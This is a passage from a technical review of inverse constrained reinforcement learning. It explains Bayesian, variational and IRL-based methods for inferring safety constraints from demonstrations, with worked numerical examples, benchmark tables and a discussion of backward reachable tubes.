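The total probability that x is forbidden is above 0.999, but for z it is 0.72. After two demonstrations, these probabilities would have been 0.51 for x and 0.15 for z, and after twenty, the probability for z would be 0.98. A robot could use these numbers to act cautiously, for example by avoiding z whenever the detour is short.

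The prior also replaces the stopping threshold. Forbidding one more place multiplies the prior by 0.1/0.9, so the most probable set gains a constraint only if that constraint makes the demonstrations more than nine times as likely. This means the natural logarithm of the likelihood must rise by more than 2.2, or an average of 2.2/N per demonstration with N demonstrations. The required average therefore shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, whereas Scobee and Sastry's threshold stays fixed. In this example, z enters the most probable set at the eighth demonstration. But somebody still has to choose the prior. With a prior of 0.01 for each place, the probability that z is forbidden is only 0.19 after ten demonstrations, while the conclusion about x hardly changes.

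The posterior also avoids the mistake of greedy selection in the five-route example, which forbade the permitted place w along with u and v. With priors of 0.1 and ten demonstrations of the only open route, u and v each have a posterior probability above 0.999 of being forbidden, while w has 0.10. The probability for w stays at its prior, as it should, because every route through w also passes through u or v, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about w.

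### Sampling constraint sets

With two places there are only four possible constraint sets, but with the 81 cells of Scobee and Sastry's grid there are 2⁸¹, about 2.4 × 10²⁴. A learner cannot list them all, so in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) sample from the posterior instead, using a method they call BICRL. They had earlier presented the idea at a workshop as *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

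A candidate answer in BICRL consists of a constraint vector, which marks each state 1 if it is forbidden and 0 if it is not, and a penalty, which is the reward the demonstrator loses by entering a forbidden state. Because of the penalty, a violation doesn't necessarily rule out a constraint. Suppose an eleventh demonstrator walks through x. With hard constraints, the learner would have to conclude that x is allowed. With a penalty of 5 units of reward, the posterior probability that x is forbidden is still 0.997.

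The sampling uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a distribution by taking random steps through it. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, write out the steps for a closely related method:

1. Pick one possible constraint at random and propose a change. Usually this means switching the constraint on or off, but at regular intervals the algorithm adds a small random amount to its penalty instead.
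2. Calculate how likely the data would be under the proposal.
3. If the likelihood is at least as high as before, accept the proposal. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old.

If the prior favours some sets over others, step 3 compares products of prior and likelihood. In the three-route example, suppose the chain is at the set that forbids only x and the proposal adds z. The product rises by a factor of 2.5, so the chain always accepts. From the larger set, a proposal to drop z is accepted 39% of the time, and a proposal to drop x about twice in 100,000. In the long run, the chain spends 72% of its time at the larger set and 28% at the smaller one, because the moves in each direction then balance. These fractions are the posterior probabilities of the two sets. The learner can therefore estimate the probability of any constraint by counting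 how often it appears along the chain.

Step 2 takes a lot of computation because BICRL must rerun the soft Bellman recursion for each proposal to calculate how a noisily optimal demonstrator would behave under the new constraint set. On a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves and 50 time steps, each run takes 32,400 updates, so a chain of 10,000 proposals would take 324 million. The greedy algorithm solved its grid world with about seven such calculations, one for each of the six constraints it accepted and one to determine that no more should be added. Since each BICRL proposal changes a single entry, the chain may also need many steps to get from one plausible explanation to a very different one.

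Papadimitriou and Brown avoid the planning by asking people for more information. A person sorts trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the likelihood depends only on that ranking. The probability that trajectory i ranks above trajectory j is

exp(βr̄ᵢ − m) / (exp(βr̄ᵢ − m) + exp(βr̄ⱼ))

where r̄ is a trajectory's average reward per step, including penalties, and m is a margin that grows with how much better the first group is than the second. To test a proposal, the algorithm only has to add up rewards along recorded trajectories. The margin lets it tell a serious violation from a minor one. In one test environment, entering one region costs 10 units and entering another costs 100, and a plain ranking would say only that the second is worse. The price is that somebody has to supply trajectories that break the rules, and rank them.

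Papadimitriou and colleagues list as an advantage of BICRL that it can learn from fragments of a trajectory, or even from unconnected state-action pairs. It can do so because its likelihood is a product of the probabilities of individual choices. Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule, by contrast, compares the frequencies of complete trajectories. The posterior can also guide the choice of further demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* guides this choice with a Gaussian process, a model that attaches an uncertainty to its estimate at every point.

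In experiments by Papadimitriou and colleagues, BICRL inferred constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer policies. They also propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combines the results. If the 81 cells were split into nine blocks of nine, each block would have only 512 possible sets of forbidden cells. This narrows the search most when the evidence about one block depends little on which cells are forbidden in another.

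The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that BICRL starts from an uninformative prior. The most obvious such prior, which treats all constraint sets as equally likely, still implies how many cells are likely to be forbidden. It gives every cell a 0.5 probability of being forbidden, so the learner expects about 40 forbidden cells in a grid of 81. If no demonstrator would have had reason to enter a cell, its probability stays at about 0.5 however many demonstrations there are.

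### A distribution at every state-action pair

A continuous space has no finite list of states to switch on and off, so Liu, Luo and colleagues use variational inference, which turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. The learner chooses a family of simple distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior.

Anwar and colleagues' network gives each state-action pair a single feasibility score, ζ(s, a). A network can instead output two positive numbers, a and b, that define a Beta distribution over possible scores. The mean is a/(a + b), and for a given mean the distribution narrows as a + b grows. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03. The network can therefore distinguish a pair that is probably permitted based on little evidence from one that is probably permitted based on a lot.

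The training objective is the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = E_q[ln P(D | ζ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

Here q is the distribution the network describes and E_q is the average over scores drawn from q. The first term rewards scores that make the demonstrations likely, and the learner follows the same kind of likelihood gradient as in Anwar and colleagues' method. The second term charges q for moving away from the prior. The objective is useful because of the identity

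ln P(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior)

which follows from substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior. The left side does not depend on q, so whatever raises the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior by the same amount. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can never exceed ln P(D), which is why it is called a lower bound.

The KL divergence between two Beta distributions has an exact formula. With a flat prior, which makes all scores from 0 to 1 equally likely, the penalty is 1.3 for Beta(9, 1) and 2.1 for Beta(90, 10), although both have a mean of 0.9. Anwar and colleagues' regulariser penalised only low scores. Liu, Luo and colleagues point out that theirs also controls the variance, so it penalises the network for being certain.

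The exact KL term compares two distributions over entire constraint functions. Liu, Luo and colleagues replace it with a sum of separate terms, one for each state-action pair in the data. This makes training in small batches easy but discards information needed for the posterior.

Treating constraints as independent loses the connection between them. Suppose a shortcut runs through two cells, c and d, and the demonstrations almost prove that it is closed, but either cell could be responsible. With priors of 0.1, the exact posterior gives c alone a probability of 0.47, d alone 0.47, and both 0.05. Each cell is then forbidden with probability 0.53, but the probability that neither is forbidden is close to zero. Two independent distributions with those probabilities would give a 22% chance that the shortcut is open. The ELBO penalises this severely, so the best independent approximation makes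 one cell certain to be forbidden and gives the other a probability of 0.1. Which cell becomes certain depends on where training starts. A sampling method would instead move between the two explanations, and its samples would show that the demonstrations do not distinguish them.

Summing the KL term over the data also changes how the learner responds to more demonstrations. In the exact ELBO, the likelihood term grows with the number of demonstrations while the prior counts only once, so the evidence gradually outweighs the prior. With the sum, both terms grow together. If every demonstration appeared twice, both would double and the best q would stay the same. In the three-route example, going from ten demonstrations to twenty should raise the probability of a ban on z from 0.72 to 0.98, but a learner using the summed KL term would not become more certain.

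State-action pairs missing from the data have no KL term. In the exact calculation, a place with no evidence keeps its prior, as w did in the five-route example. Here the network instead extrapolates both the score and its certainty from other places, and nothing in the objective lowers that certainty far from the data.

### Results on robots and on the highway

Liu, Luo and colleagues compared their method with the three methods they had adapted from Anwar and colleagues' paper. They used agents trained with the true constraints as experts and discarded any demonstration that violated a constraint. They trained each method with five random seeds on the robot tasks and three on the highway tasks. The table shows the average reward collected before any violation and, in brackets, the share of test runs with a violation.

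| Task | GAIL-style | Binary classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,478 (0%) | 870 (47%) | 3,025 (40%) | 3,806 (0%) |
| Ant | 7,214 (0%) | 11,956 (0%) | 8,546 (0%) | 13,670 (2%) |
| Pole balancing | 0.85 (100%) | 5.73 (58%) | 1.02 (73%) | 6.64 (39%) |
| Walking robot | 28 (0%) | 49 (0%) | 127 (19%) | 93 (7%) |
| Swimming robot | 578 (42%) | 142 (84%) | 64 (88%) | 191 (59%) |
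| Highway, speed | −19.3 (14%) | −0.3 (33%) | 1.0 (31%) | −0.9 (24%) |
| Highway, distance | −17.0 (19%) | 3.8 (33%) | 2.2 (41%) | 4.6 (31%) |

The variational method got the highest reward on four of the seven tasks, and its only worst result on either measure was its 2% violation rate on Ant. Liu, Luo and colleagues attribute this to how the method handles uncertainty. They argue that the agent's policy is cautious because it has to satisfy constraints sampled from the distribution. This is reasonable, but the methods also use different regularisers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the handling of uncertainty.

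Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On the walking robot, the variational method's average reward of 93 has a standard deviation of 94. On the highway, three of the methods average between −1 and 5, with standard deviations of 10 to 12. Liu, Luo and colleagues report that many of the differences are statistically significant, but they tested agents from one seed at a time over 100 runs and then averaged the p-values. This shows that particular trained agents differ, but it is weaker evidence that the same method would perform best again after retraining.

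The absolute results are also modest. In the pole-balancing task, a cart earns 0.1 per step on the right-hand side and up to 1 per step on the left, where a constraint stops it from going too far. An agent that balanced the pole on the right for all 100 steps would earn 10, which is more than the average reward of any of the four methods.

The highway simulator contains 3,041 recorded scenarios. The speed limit was 40 metres per second and the minimum distance to other cars was 20 metres. Liu, Luo and colleagues had considered stricter rules, since a two-second gap at the average speed would be about 60 metres, but at that distance even an agent that knew the constraint often drove off the road to keep the gap. The GAIL-style method had the fewest violations in both highway tasks, but it also left the road far more often than the others, which explains its very low rewards. None of the methods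 reliably prevented collisions. When the experimenters imposed both rules at once, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell considerably.

They tested random dynamics by adding Gaussian noise to the robots' movements at every step. The methods generally worked until the noise reached a scale of about 0.1. A little noise even reduced violations for the maximum-entropy method and the binary classifier by making them learn stricter constraints. This test is milder than Baert and colleagues' grid with random moves, where the variational method failed, because small errors in every direction largely cancel out over a long run, while one wrong move in a grid can leave the agent on a different route.

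### Separating ignorance from randomness

A learner can be unsure about a constraint because it has too little data (epistemic uncertainty) or because the world is random (aleatoric uncertainty). More demonstrations can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. If only half of all drivers consider a manoeuvre safe, a score of 0.5 is right no matter how many recordings the learner has.

Xu and Liu proposed a way to separate the two at the ICLR conference in 2024, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey. It uses several versions of the constraint network and asks how much they disagree. The measure is

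I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is the entropy of a prediction. If every network predicts 0.5, both terms are 0.69 and I is zero, so the networks agree that the answer is uncertain. If half predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but each network is nearly certain. The second term falls to 0.06 and I rises to 0.64, which indicates ignorance. To get different networks cheaply, Xu and Liu use dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units each time it runs.

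Xu and Liu subtract a multiple of I from the training objective, so that training reduces the learner's ignorance. But networks can also reduce their disagreement by agreeing on a wrong answer. Xu and Liu therefore add generated trajectories to the training data, putting those labelled feasible with the expert's data and those labelled infeasible with the agent's. These trajectories can fill gaps in the data, but the demonstrator did not label them. Wrongly labelled trajectories would make the learner more confident without making it better informed.

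### Letting the user choose the confidence

A posterior is useful only if the system acts on it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian and others) objects that earlier Bayesian methods calculate a distribution and then return only its mean. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) have the same mean, so a policy based on the mean ignores how much evidence there was. Their method instead lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

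They define a trajectory's feasibility as the fraction of people who would judge it safe, and describe the learner's uncertainty about that fraction with a Beta distribution. For 90% confidence, they take the distribution's 10% quantile, the value that the true fraction exceeds with probability 0.9.

| Distribution | Mean | Score at 90% confidence | Score at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
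| Beta(90, 10) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Requiring more confidence lowers the score sharply and makes the constraint much stricter when there is little evidence, but it makes little difference with ten times the evidence. During training, the quantile replaces ζ in the likelihood.

For this to work, the distribution has to narrow as demonstrations accumulate. The network compares the trajectory in question with each demonstration and produces two numbers between 0 and 1 for each comparison. Subramanian and colleagues treat these as fractional counts of evidence for and against feasibility, and add them up to get the parameters of the Beta distribution. Fifty demonstrations can supply up to fifty counts in favour, which corrects the variational method's insensitivity to the amount of data. However, the total can be just as high when the demonstrations are nearly identical, even though together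 they may contain little more information than one.

The user can also use this calculation to decide whether to collect more data. To do so, the user also specifies how much reward the final policy should earn. The learner infers a constraint at the chosen confidence level, trains a policy under it and checks the reward. With few demonstrations, the constraint will be very strict and the reward low. If the reward falls short, the user collects more demonstrations, which should allow a looser constraint at the same confidence, and tries again.

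This test can show that there are enough demonstrations, but a failure doesn't always mean that more would help. In the three-route example, an agent that must avoid x can earn at most −5, so if the user sets a target of −4, the test would fail no matter how many demonstrations were added. To choose a suitable target, the user needs to know roughly what reward the true constraint allows, for instance from the rewards the demonstrators earned.

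### Are the probabilities right?

A learner's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the constraints it gives a probability of 0.7 should be real. To check this, one could run the learner in many environments with known constraints, group its predictions by stated probability, and count how many in each group were correct.

Liu, Luo and colleagues' benchmark measures rewards and violations, which cannot show whether a learner's probabilities are calibrated. A policy can avoid every violation even if the learner assigns far too high a probability to constraints that don't exist. Their grid worlds would allow a rough check, because calibrated probabilities should add up, on average, to the actual number of forbidden cells. The variational method, like the others, generally recovered constraint sets that were too large there, which is not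 encouraging. BICRL's reported gains in accuracy and safety don't show calibration either, because a best guess can be correct whether the learner gave it a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

Even an exact posterior is calibrated only if its assumptions are correct. In the three-route example, a learner that assumes β = 1 and priors of 0.1 assigns probability 0.72 to z being forbidden after ten demonstrations of the middle route. The table shows how often z would actually be forbidden in such cases if the demonstrators' β or the frequency of constraints differed from those assumptions.

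| True frequency of each constraint | True β = 0.5 | True β = 1 | True β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The learner's 0.72 is correct only in the middle cell. If the demonstrators are more careful than the learner assumes, they would avoid the longest route even without a constraint, so the learner treats the route's absence as stronger evidence of a constraint than it is.

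Using the same evidence twice has a similar effect. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes BICRL as using the posterior from one run as the prior for the next. This is sound if each run has new demonstrations. If a second run used the same ten demonstrations, the probability for z would rise from 0.72 to 0.98 without any new information.

Subramanian and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the model. A 90% quantile gives a constraint with a 90% chance of being strict enough if the true feasibility follows the learned Beta distribution. But their training objective chooses the fractional counts that make the demonstrations most likely, and does not check them against anyone's judgement of what is safe. Without such a check, changing the confidence level still makes the constraint stricter or looser, but the stated level may not be the actual chance that the constraint is strict enough.

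More data can correct some of these errors. Suppose constraints occur one time in ten and the true β is 2, but the learner assumes β = 1. After twenty demonstrations of the middle route, the learner assigns z a probability of 0.98, when the correct figure is 0.58. After fifty, the learner's figure is 1.00 and the correct one is 0.98, because even careful demonstrators would probably have taken the longest route at least once in fifty trips if it had been open.

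## Constraints compared with reward penalties, and reuse in new tasks

In the neural version of the maximum-entropy model, a low feasibility score has the same effect as a loss of reward. The weight of a trajectory is exp(βR(ξ)) ζ(ξ), and since ζ equals exp(ln ζ),

exp(βR(ξ)) ζ(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ) + ln ζ(ξ))

The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps, so its logarithm is their sum. Leaving out discounting, the model therefore describes a demonstrator without constraints whose reward for each step is

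R(s, a) + ln ζ(s, a) / β

The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is never positive, so the correction is always a penalty or zero. With β = 1, a score of 0.5 reduces the reward by 0.7 and a score of 0.01 reduces it by 4.6. The penalty is infinite only at a score of exactly zero, which a sigmoid never reaches.

A low score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reward at stake. In the two-bridge example, the lower bridge saves four steps, each worth one unit of reward. If the network gives that bridge a score of 0.01, the model predicts that the demonstrator still crosses it 35% of the time, although most readers would take such a score to mean the bridge is forbidden. If the bridge saved ten steps with the same score, it would be by far the most popular route.

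Anwar and colleagues, and most of those who followed them, could subtract the penalty from the reward and use ordinary reinforcement learning. Why do they train the policy with a constrained solver instead?

### What the multiplier adds

The constrained solver adds one part, a multiplier λ that rises until the policy stays within its budget. Anwar and colleagues need it because their cost, 1 − ζ, is at most 1 for a whole trajectory, so without a multiplier any reward above 1 could outweigh the cost.

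Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, write the problem as a game that shows the multiplier's role clearly:

max over c, max over λ, min over π of [J(π_E, R − λc) − J(π, R − λc)]

Here π_E is the expert's policy, c is the cost function, and J(π, f) is the expected total of f when an agent follows π. One side picks a policy to maximize reward after penalties, while the other picks a cost and a multiplier to make the expert's reward after penalties as high as possible relative to that policy's. With no cost, the expert on the upper bridge gets a reward of −10 and the best policy gets −6, a difference of −4. With a penalty of 5 on the lower bridge, the best policy also takes the upper bridge, and the difference is zero. The difference can't be positive because the expert's policy is always one of the available choices.

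Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the game uses c and λ only as a product, so a learner that can choose c can choose one that is already scaled correctly, without a separate λ. Their theorem requires the allowed cost functions to form a convex cone, which means in particular that every non-negative multiple of an allowed c is also allowed. Removing λ is the same as fixing it at 1, which is already an option in the full game, so removing it cannot raise the game's value. It cannot lower the value either, because λc is itself an allowed cost function that the learner can choose directly.

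The remaining problem is to learn a correction to a known reward by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Hugessen and colleagues also prove that if rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, a solution to the ordinary IRL problem solves the constrained one.

A network whose cost output is capped at 1 does not meet the condition, since doubling a cost of 0.8 gives 1.6. An unbounded output layer meets it, but Kim and colleagues' proof that their algorithm converges then no longer applies, because it requires a bounded set of cost functions. Hugessen and colleagues reply that deep networks rarely satisfy the assumptions of such proofs.

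### Testing the simpler method

Their basic version clips the cost to between 0 and 20, which strictly speaking breaks the theorem's condition again, and rescales the rewards. A fuller version makes three changes:

- It replaces clipping with an output that can grow without limit, and penalises the square of any cost that the network assigns to the expert's own steps.
- It uses separate critics, networks that predict future totals, for the reward and the cost. The reward stays the same throughout training but the cost keeps changing.
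- It periodically resets the last layer of the cost critic, because networks trained for a long time on old targets become slow to learn new ones.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the methods on the five robot tasks from Liu, Luo and colleagues' benchmark, with five random seeds and 5 million training steps per run. They compared four summary statistics of reward and four of violations, pooled over the tasks. Compared with the maximum-entropy method with a multiplier, the basic version had significantly fewer violations on three of the four statistics and generally higher rewards, though the reward differences were often not significant. The fuller version was significantly better on all four reward statistics and three of the four violation statistics. Most of its improvement over the basic version came from the first change. Separate critics alone slightly reduced rewards, and resets alone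 slightly increased violations, but the two together helped a little.

They also tested the methods on demonstrations that included violations. On HalfCheetah, both methods kept violations near zero even when 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrated trajectories broke the constraint. The simpler method tended to get more reward, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

These results do not isolate the effect of removing the multiplier, because the simpler method trained its policies with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses past experience, while the older one used PPO. When Hugessen and colleagues tried the older method with soft actor-critic, none of six combinations of learning rates worked consistently. Results also varied a lot between seeds on individual tasks. They conclude that IRL can compete with the constrained approach, and explicitly do not claim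 that it is always better. The practical case for the simpler method is stronger, since they had to tune only one learning rate, choosing between two values for each task.

The squared penalty keeps the learned costs low only where the expert went, so permitted places that the expert didn't visit can still have high learned costs.

The blog post *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* applies the same method to a small robot car that should stay in the right-hand lane. The known reward was speed, and the demonstrations came from a controller with access to the lane's exact position. On the larger of two simulated tracks, the learned penalty nearly doubled the time in the correct lane compared with training on speed alone. Policies trained with a hand-written reward, or with IRL that had no known reward, stayed in the lane even more but hardly moved. The learned penalty therefore gave a useful balance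 between speed and lane-keeping, but the car did not always stay in the lane. The best policy from the smaller track also managed a few turns around a real track.

### When the reward changes

A penalty large enough for one task may be too small for the next. Suppose a learner adds a penalty of 5 to the lower bridge, where each step saved is worth 1. This explains why the expert avoided the bridge, since crossing would have saved only 4 steps. If the agent then gets a new destination for which the bridge saves 12 steps, it crosses, because it gains 12 and loses 5. A change in the dynamics can have the same effect. If the penalty applies to meeting the lion, and the lion is on the bridge only half the time in the new environment, the expected penalty is 2.5, so the agent crosses even to save the original 4 steps.

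Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They define a feasible correction as any addition to the reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. A penalty on the lower bridge meets this definition, but so does a bonus of 5 for crossing the upper one. An agent whose new task is nowhere near the river might make a detour to collect that bonus.

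Their conditions on a cost function are more specific. If an action the expert never takes would earn more reward than the expert's choice, it must lead to a higher cost, since otherwise the expert would have taken it. If the action would earn no more reward, its cost must not exceed that of the expert's choice, because the reward already explains why the expert avoids it.

Checking which actions would have earned more takes data. For S states, A actions, discount factor γ and accuracy ε, Yue and colleagues give these upper bounds on the number of samples, ignoring logarithmic terms:

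| What the learner infers | Upper bound on samples |
|---|---|
| Reward correction | 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Cost function | γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |

R is the largest possible reward, and σ grows as the smallest non-zero difference in reward between an action and the expert's behaviour shrinks. Ignoring σ and R, the second bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. This suggests, but does not prove, that the second method needs more data, because a method may need less data than its upper bound. The same accuracy ε also need not mean equally safe behaviour, because ε measures errors in corrections in one case and errors in costs in the other.

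The ranking reverses for transfer to a new environment. Yue and colleagues prove that a transferred cost function preserves safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share, while differences in rewards or dynamics can cancel out a transferred reward correction. They also prove that if the two environments differ by no more than a given limit, a policy trained with the transferred cost function is within ε of optimal. They report that experiments in several environments support both findings, that the correction needs less data and that it can lose safety when transferred.

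Hugessen and colleagues, however, claim that their method loses nothing in transfer. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because Hugessen and colleagues do not propose carrying the penalty over unchanged. They would treat it as a cost in the new task and let a constrained solver find a new multiplier. In the bridge example, any multiplier above 2.4 turns the penalty of 5 into more than 12, and the agent stays off the lower bridge. Recalculating the multiplier keeps the agent safe in a new task, and a learner can do that however it found the cost.

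The multiplier also enlarges mistakes. If the learner had wrongly put a cost of 0.5 on the upper bridge, the same multiplier would raise it to at least 1.2. With a budget of zero, the multiplier would keep rising, because every short route would have a cost. Hugessen and colleagues argue for transfer but did not test it in their robot experiments, so they give no evidence of how often such errors matter.

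Chou and colleagues similarly argued in 2018 that in safety-critical settings an explicit unsafe set is more useful than a softened penalty. An autonomous car, for example, must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), Lindner and others go further and prove that IRL cannot guarantee safety. Their alternative, which works without knowledge of the demonstrators' rewards, requires a new policy's average features to be a weighted average of those in the demonstrations. If costs are weighted sums of the features and every demonstration stayed within the cost limits, any such policy will too. Kim and colleagues object that an agent confined to mixtures of old behaviour could do very badly on a new task.

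### Pooling demonstrations from several tasks

Kim and colleagues address the opposite danger, a constraint that forbids too much when reused in a new task. If the learner's policy has an entropy bonus, the cost that best separates that policy from the expert's forbids everything the expert did not do, as unrestricted maximum likelihood does. This is harmless in the original task but could make another task impossible.

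The single-task algorithm also alternates forward and constraint steps. The forward step uses the expert's cost under the current constraint as its budget. The constraint step searches for the constraint that maximises the cost of all policies trained so far relative to the expert's, minus a regulariser that limits how much the constraint changes between rounds. Unlike the likelihood-based methods, the algorithm does not assume that experts choose trajectories in proportion to their exponentiated reward.

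The accompanying theorem bounds how a learned policy behaves, but doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the true constraint. Training under at least one of the constraints the algorithm produces gives a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and whose true cost exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T. Here T is the number of steps in an episode, and ε̄ is the average regret, which measures how much worse the sequence of chosen constraints did than the best single constraint in hindsight. With a suitable update rule, ε̄ shrinks towards zero as training continues.

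The claim about reward follows from the choice of budget, which the expert always meets. The best policy within that budget therefore earns at least as much reward as the expert, even if the expert is not optimal. The theorem does not identify which constraint is the good one, and the algorithm picks the one that does best on validation data.

To avoid forbidding too much, Kim and colleagues use demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment. Each task has its own known reward, but all share the same dynamics and constraint. The algorithm trains a policy for each task, with its own multiplier, and chooses one constraint to separate the pooled policies from the pooled experts. It considers only constraints under which the experts' total cost is at most zero in each task. If costs cannot be negative, any place that demonstrators visited in one task must therefore have zero cost in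 every task.

Pooling demonstrations from different tasks can provide evidence that more demonstrations of one task never would. In the five-route example, every route through the permitted place w also passed through a forbidden place, so nobody visited w. A second task that began at w would show that w is allowed. Coverage also grows quickly with the number of tasks. If each task's demonstrations visited a random fifth of the permitted cells, one task would leave 80% of them unvisited and ten tasks would leave 11%. Real tasks overlap more because people tend to share the same main routes, so coverage grows more slowly.

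Kim and colleagues tested pooling with a simulated Ant robot in a maze. They made the walls permeable, so that only the constraint could keep the robot in the corridors, and counted each step spent passing through a wall as one violation. In each of ten tasks, the robot started on the left and had to reach a different goal in the rightmost column. With data from all ten tasks, the policies matched the experts in reward and violations after one round, and the constraint came to resemble the real maze over further rounds. A network trained on only one task inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the other tasks.

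Combining ten separately trained networks did not work either, whether the experimenters averaged their outputs or took the maximum. This makes sense, because if only one task's demonstrations use a corridor, the other nine networks classify it as a wall. Taking the minimum would be closer to the logic of pooling, since a corridor would then count as open if any one network classified it as open.

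In two simpler tests, the Ant had to stay below a certain speed or on one side of a diagonal line. The algorithm recovered both rules from a single task, but the experimenters had limited the constraint to a linear function of the relevant variable, speed or position. This restriction supplied much of the answer in advance, as in the transfer from Ant to the Point robot. When the experimenters added noise to the experts' actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the rules exactly, although the learned policies got more reward than the experts and were just as safe.

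Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which a pooled constraint is safe for tasks nobody has demonstrated. Under the first, the true constraint can be recovered exactly, up to scale. This requires as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must limit every policy without any policy being a mixture of the others. Scobee and Sastry's small grid has 648 state-action pairs, so it would need 648 such policies.

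The second condition asks only for safety on average, over new tasks from the same distribution as the old ones. The number of tasks must be on the order of

ln(M/δ) (2T)² / ε²

where M is the number of candidate constraints, δ is the accepted chance of failure and ε is the allowed error in estimating a constraint's average excess cost. To estimate it to within a tenth of its maximum of 2T, with a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 1,700 tasks, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. The success with ten tasks in the maze therefore owes more to the maze's simplicity than to either guarantee.

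### States from which it is too late to stop

Even with unlimited demonstrations, the learner may not recover the rule the demonstrator had in mind. A car travelling at v m/s that can brake at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The table gives this distance for two cars approaching a wall, ignoring reaction time.

| Speed | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 6 m |
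| 20 m/s | 40 m | 25 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 56 m |

The only real rule is not to hit the wall. But a careful driver of the first car never gets within 40 metres of it at 20 m/s, because a crash would then be unavoidable. The recordings would look the same if a law forbade being that close at that speed.

Control engineers call the states where failure has happened the failure set, and the larger set of states from which the system cannot be guaranteed to avoid failure the backward reachable tube. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, by Qadri and others, proves that demonstrations look the same whether the constraint is the failure set or the tube. Any policy that never fails must also stay out of the tube, and any policy that stays out of the tube never fails, because the tube contains the failure set.

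They then show that, with perfect optimisation, one round of a method like Kim and colleagues' recovers the tube. The learner starts without a constraint and visits every state. The best classifier for telling its states from the expert's gives each state the score

ln(learner's visit frequency / expert's visit frequency)

This score is infinite in every state the expert never visits. If the expert acts randomly enough to sometimes reach every safe state, only the states in the tube have an infinite score.

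That condition on the expert is hard to meet. The classifier gives the same infinite score to a state from which failure is unavoidable and to a safe state that no demonstration visited. With limited demonstrations, the inferred constraint therefore includes the tube and every safe state missing from the data. Using several tasks leaves fewer such states.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result with two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle, under a disturbance of up to 0.6 units of speed in each direction. The agile car could reverse at a speed of 0.9, enough to resist a direct push, while the less agile car could reverse at only 0.1. They ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on about 200 demonstrations for each car, all with different starts and goals. They also computed the true tubes numerically on a grid of 8 million cells. The learned constraints looked similar to the tubes,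 and the less agile car's constraint was clearly larger. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations barely covered.

If the car that brakes at 8 m/s² has to obey a constraint learned from the car that brakes at 5 m/s², it will start braking from 20 m/s at 40 metres from the wall, 15 metres earlier than necessary. If the weaker car has to obey the better car's constraint, the constraint alone does not ensure that it brakes early enough. The constraint permits a speed of 20 m/s at 30 metres because the better car can still stop from there, but the weaker car would hit the wall at 10 m/s even under full braking. A policy that plans ahead would start braking the weaker car at 40 metres, because braking later would lead to forbidden states. A controller that only checks whether the next state is permitted would brake too late and crash.

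Qadri and colleagues also warn that a constraint from a moderately agile system makes a less agile one too cautious. The example of the two cars seems to contradict this, since under the better car's constraint the weaker car brakes at 40 metres, where it should. If the more agile system can do everything the less agile one can, then any state that is hopeless for the more agile system is also hopeless for the less agile one. Forbidding such states therefore takes away nothing that the less agile system could have used safely.

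Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. With these two cars, this would return the better car's tube, which still forbids being within 25 metres of the wall at 20 m/s. The approach needs at least one demonstrator that can stop almost instantly, or several with different kinds of limitations.

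### Using a learned constraint as a safety filter

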